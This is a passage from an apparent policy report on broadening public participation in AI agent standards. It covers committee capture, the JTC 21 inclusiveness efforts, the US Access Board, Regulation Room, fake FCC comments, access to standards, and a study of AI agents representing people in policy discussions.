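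Balance on a committee also does not stop one side from packing a later vote. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association considered allowing plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, in its model electrical code. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies broke none of the association's rules. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that they had no immunity from antitrust law, and a plastic conduit maker kept its damages award. The association's own rules offered no such remedy, and the plastic conduit maker got one only because it could afford the lawsuit.

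No study seems to compare similar standards written with and without a balance rule. The rule plausibly stops one group from winning by numbers alone, but it cannot bring in a hospital or union that never applies for a seat.

### The inclusiveness group at JTC 21

JTC 21 has relied on encouragement instead of caps. In January 2023 it created a task group on inclusiveness after a joint initiative by Small Business Standards and ETUC. ETUC leads the group, and a representative of the consumer body ANEC is co-chair. In CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization*, the group defines inclusiveness as interested parties being able to participate effectively and committees duly considering their views.

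The group has mostly published information. Its newsletter, started in January 2024, follows drafts and ballot dates at JTC 21 and SC 42 and reached several hundred people by April 2025. The group also published two documents on good practice in March 2025. In April the group and the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, invited selected civil society organisations to an online workshop where the editors of the risk management standard explained their draft. A later draft of that standard received more than 1,300 comments, according to ETUC, which does not break them down by sender or outcome.

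The group also ran the March 2025 survey of JTC 21's participants that the European Commission cited to the Ombudsman. The survey asked about their country, gender, experience, time commitments and knowledge of the AI Act, and whose interests they represented. The group planned to compare the answers with plenary attendance to track changes over time (ETUC, 2025). JTC 21 published the results internally in August, and September's newsletter said a public synthesis would appear in the next issue. The November issue did not include one, and December's account of the survey listed its topics but gave no figures.

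The group may have had a good reason, such as a low response rate, but outsiders cannot check what the Commission said about the committee's make-up.

At the November 2025 plenary, the group proposed more inclusive national committees, greater public awareness, clear performance indicators and more training for experts (CEN-CENELEC, 2025). Starting with the national committees makes sense because national bodies hold the votes. Of the 14 EU member states that answered a survey, 8 had no office or contact person to help small firms, societal groups or academics take part in national standards work (SBS, 2024).

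Other decisions that autumn made it harder for newcomers to join. The small groups meant to finish delayed drafts were to consist of "already active experts". CEN and CENELEC also postponed new proposals not directly linked to the Commission's request until after the public enquiry on the requested standards. Some experts objected, ETUC reported, and JTC 21's chair wrote an implementation plan that took their concerns into account. Both measures should speed up the standards. But a consumer group bringing its own proposal on agents in late 2025 would have had to wait, and the inclusiveness group can only make recommendations.

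Business associations also sent most of the 200 contributions the European Commission received in 2025 when it asked for evidence on how to revise its law on standardisation. ETUC (2025) called this "normal", since standard-setting is mainly an activity by and for business, but argued that others must be able to take part when a standard affects them.

### Reserved seats at the US Access Board

The US Access Board is a small federal agency that writes accessibility requirements. Its rules under Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act cover the technology that federal agencies buy, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to care about them. In 2006 the Board set up an advisory committee to help it update these rules and its guidelines for telecommunications equipment.

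The committee's 41 members included technology companies such as IBM and Microsoft, trade associations, disability organisations such as the American Council of the Blind, and government agencies. Members also came from the European Commission, Canada, Australia and Japan. Federal law requires such committees to have a fair balance of viewpoints and, with some exceptions, to meet in public. The members spent about a year and a half drafting recommended requirements together, so disability groups could argue over the wording before the agency had a proposal of its own to defend.

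The Board took much longer to turn the committee's report into a rule:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2006 | The committee begins meeting |
| April 2008 | It delivers its report |
| March 2010 | The Board publishes a first draft for comment |
| December 2011 | The Board publishes a second draft |
| February 2015 | The Board formally proposes a rule |
| January 2017 | The Board publishes the final rule |
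| January 2018 | Federal agencies have to comply |

Nearly nine years passed between the report and the final rule, during which the iPad went on sale and smartphones became common. Joint drafting does not seem to have caused the delay. An earlier committee of 27 members, with a similar mix, reported in May 1999, and the Board issued its rule in December 2000. Congress had set a deadline for that rule, which the Board missed by about ten months, but set none for the later update.

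There appears to be no published count of how much of the 2008 text reached the 2017 rule, but the rule did follow the committee's recommendation to organise requirements by what a product does instead of by product type. The committee had also tried to match its web requirements to version 2.0 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which the W3C was then finishing, and the 2017 rule incorporated 38 of the W3C's criteria by reference. Carpenter and colleagues' method of matching phrases would understate the committee's influence, because the Board adopted much of the committee's policy in the W3C's words.

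The final rule left out some requests. Disability groups had pressed for real-time text, which sends each character as the user types it, so that a deaf caller can follow and interrupt a conversation. The rule omitted it because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was dealing with the subject in its own rules.

The Board was an unusually favourable place to try this. Accessibility is its mission, and the law requires a majority of its 13 public members to be people with disabilities. The disability organisations also had specialists who could discuss screen readers with Microsoft's engineers. NIST could copy the committee for agent standards, with seats for groups such as hospitals, unions and disabled people. But NIST has a different mission, so the result would depend more on whether officials wanted to use the advice and had a deadline.

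### Regulation Room and the fake comments

From 2010, researchers at Cornell University tested a way for people to comment on proposed rules that took much less commitment than a year and a half on a committee. They ran a website, Regulation Room, with the US Department of Transportation. Staff divided each proposed rule into short topics in plain language and publicised the rule among the people it would affect. Trained moderators, many of them students, replied to comments by asking for details or pointing to the relevant part of the rule. The team then summarised the discussion, let participants correct the summary, and filed it with the department as a formal comment.

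The busiest of the early discussions was about airline passengers' rights, including long waits on the tarmac, baggage fees and compensation for bumped passengers. The Cornell team counted about 19,000 visitors to the site, of whom roughly 1,200 registered and around 350, or fewer than 2%, wrote some 930 comments. A rule about electronic recorders in trucks attracted fewer than a hundred commenters. Most commenters said they had never taken part in a rulemaking before, so the site did bring in newcomers, though not many.

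The department's 2011 final rule discussed views from the site alongside the other comments, which shows that officials read them. It is harder to show that the site changed anything. For example, the department raised the compensation for bumped passengers, but it had proposed this before the discussion opened. The researchers thought the site's main value was situated knowledge, their term for facts that people learn from living or working with a problem. A receptionist who knows how long it takes to undo an AI agent's double booking has this kind of knowledge.

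In 2017, the FCC received over 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The New York Attorney General concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake.

Fake comments supported both sides of the dispute. Broadband companies funded a campaign for repeal that produced about 8.5 million comments in the names of people who had not agreed to send them. Marketing firms promised to recruit real supporters, often by offering gift cards or prize draws, but some copied names from old lists or made up the consent. About 9.3 million comments supporting net neutrality used invented names, and a 19-year-old college student submitted most of them with automated software.

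Counting the submissions would have shown mainly who had better software or a larger budget. To find real opinion, Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford, set aside form letters and duplicates. Of the roughly 800,000 comments that remained, 99.7% opposed repeal. These still came only from people who had chosen to write, so they could not show what the whole public thought. The FCC repealed the rules anyway and said it relied on the legal and economic arguments, not on the number of comments.

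The 350 airline passengers were not a representative sample either. Their comments were still useful because moderators could ask a passenger what had happened and how long it took, and an official could check the answer. Language models have since made fake comments harder to spot, because a campaign can now give every invented person a different story. Follow-up questions are a weaker safeguard if software can also answer them. Agencies may need to verify that commenters are real people, which would discourage some of those they most want to hear from, such as employees who fear their employer.

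### Free access to standards

Agencies publish proposed rules for free, but many standards bodies charge for their documents. In 2018 two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards on toys. The Commission refused, citing the standards body's commercial interests, and the EU's General Court agreed. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice reversed that decision. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because harmonised standards form part of EU law through their legal effects and people must be able to read the law that applies to them. The Court did not rule that the standards had no copyright.

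The Commission has since received requests for other harmonised standards, and some national standards bodies have provided limited access to the affected documents. ISO and IEC sued the Commission in December 2024 to annul its decision to release standards that belong to them.

The ruling has so far done little to help people who want to influence the AI standards. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that a standard becomes part of EU law only after the Official Journal cites it. By February 2026 the Journal had cited none for the AI Act. The Commission also holds that the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, and that releasing drafting papers would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

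The European Ombudsman was less certain. In an April 2026 letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman pointed out that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. A later case could therefore still make them public, but only if the Commission has them. When Corporate Europe Observatory requested the experts' affiliations and one working group's minutes, the Commission replied that it did not hold them.

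Free access could also reduce the income of national standards bodies. CEN-CENELEC's *survey on bmi and digital maturity* found that sales of single documents bring in, on average, over a third of its national members' revenue. If those sales fell, the national bodies would have to ask governments for money or charge participants more, which could keep out the small organisations that free access is meant to help. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, calls for both easier public access and adequate funding for participation.

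Free access alone seems to do little to broaden participation in agent standards. Anyone can read the IETF's drafts, NIST's guidance and the Model Context Protocol without paying, yet their known participants include very few hospitals, schools or shops. Free access matters more once a standard is in force. A job applicant rejected by an AI system could read what the employer's supplier had to log, and a lawyer or journalist could check whether the standard required too little.

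### Panels, and agents that speak for people

An agency that invites comments hears from whoever replies. The organisers of a citizens' panel instead choose the participants, often by lot, so that together they resemble the population. This reduces the bias towards people with time and strong opinions, though people can still decline to take part. The panel hears from experts, discusses the issue and makes recommendations.

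A representative panel can still lack influence. In 2019 the French government convened 150 people, chosen by lot, to propose ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions. President Macron had promised to pass their proposals on "without filter", but the government dropped or weakened many of the 149 they made. At their last session, members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had handled their work. Standards bodies would have even less reason to follow a panel, because they don't answer to voters.

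Panels are also expensive, and few people could attend a discussion of every agent protocol. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could represent people instead. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind. In their system, an agent interviews a person about a policy question and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other people's agents. Another AI model drafts the group's policy and revises it after each round.

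The researchers first had simulated people write a general statement on how to govern swarms of AI agents. The simulated people agreed almost immediately in all 1,000 discussions, which made the exercise a poor test of conflict. The researchers then had them divide a fixed budget among four priorities. For AI and privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, less data collection, and personal ownership of data.

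They measured each person's influence by how close the group's budget came to the one that person had wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

Suppose a person wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four priorities, and the group gives each priority 25. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. Subtracting half of that from 100 gives a similarity of 80. Two budgets with no spending in common would have a similarity of 0.

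Across 5,947 discussions, the researchers randomly varied the agents' instructions, their speaking order and the AI models behind them. Agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferred figures. Exaggerating the figures helped, but less than stating them honestly. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Whether an agent relied on logic or personal stories made no significant difference.

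Results also depended on the model. People whose agents ran on Claude Opus 5 got outcomes closer to their wishes than people with any of the other four models, and those with Mistral Large did worst. The differences were smaller when the researchers repeated the test with five Gemini models. Such differences raise the same problem of paid expertise as in financial rulemaking, since a company could pay for a better agent and for someone who knew how to instruct it.

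#### What the human participants thought

For the main experiment, the researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, an online survey platform, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. Of the 814 people who finished, 68 failed an attention check, which left 746. Each person tried three ways of setting an AI safety budget, in random order and on different topics:

- They joined a discussion themselves, alongside four AI agents that played other people.
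- An agent interviewed them and then took their place in the discussion.
- A single AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget alone.

On a scale from 1 to 10, people rated their satisfaction at an average of 7.6 when speaking for themselves, 6.9 when represented by an agent and 6.1 with the single model. Agents therefore closed a little over half of the gap between the single model and direct participation. The paper reports a figure of 68%, which comes from a separate satisfaction questionnaire. It also reports that agents closed 82% of the gap in perceived fairness, and that the remaining difference between agents and direct participation was not statistically significant.

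Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented their opinions accurately, but one complained, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled", and others felt they had lost control after a short interview. People changed their own budgets more when they took part directly (15.4 percentage points) than when an agent stood in (13.9). Someone who sends an agent has fewer chances to hear an argument and reconsider.

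Their greatest worry about agents was manipulation, followed by bias and a loss of diversity in the views expressed. About 80% were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate the system to gain undue influence over the policy. The experiment with simulated people supports this concern, since simple instructions were enough to shift the result.

Anthis and colleagues measured how people felt about the process, not whether it produced better policies. No real decision depended on the budgets. In the direct discussions, each participant talked only with AI agents, so the experiment did not compare agents with a meeting of people. Participants split evenly when asked to imagine that comparison. People who already used AI were also more satisfied with all three methods, so the results may overstate how satisfied groups that rarely use it would be. The researchers recommend using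 agents to supplement human participation, not replace it.

Agents could still help people follow standards work. An agent could read the IETF's mailing lists for a guesthouse owner, explain a draft on agent payments and pass on the owner's objection. The researchers also suggest that agents could take part in discussions of information that organisations cannot share publicly, which might include the confidential drafts at JTC 21. The owner would then have to trust an agent's account of a document they were not allowed to read.

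A standards body that accepted such agents would need to limit each person to one agent, or a company could send thousands, much as the broadband campaign sent letters in other people's names. Enforcing that limit would require a reliable way to link each agent to the person it represents, and NIST and the IETF are still working on one.
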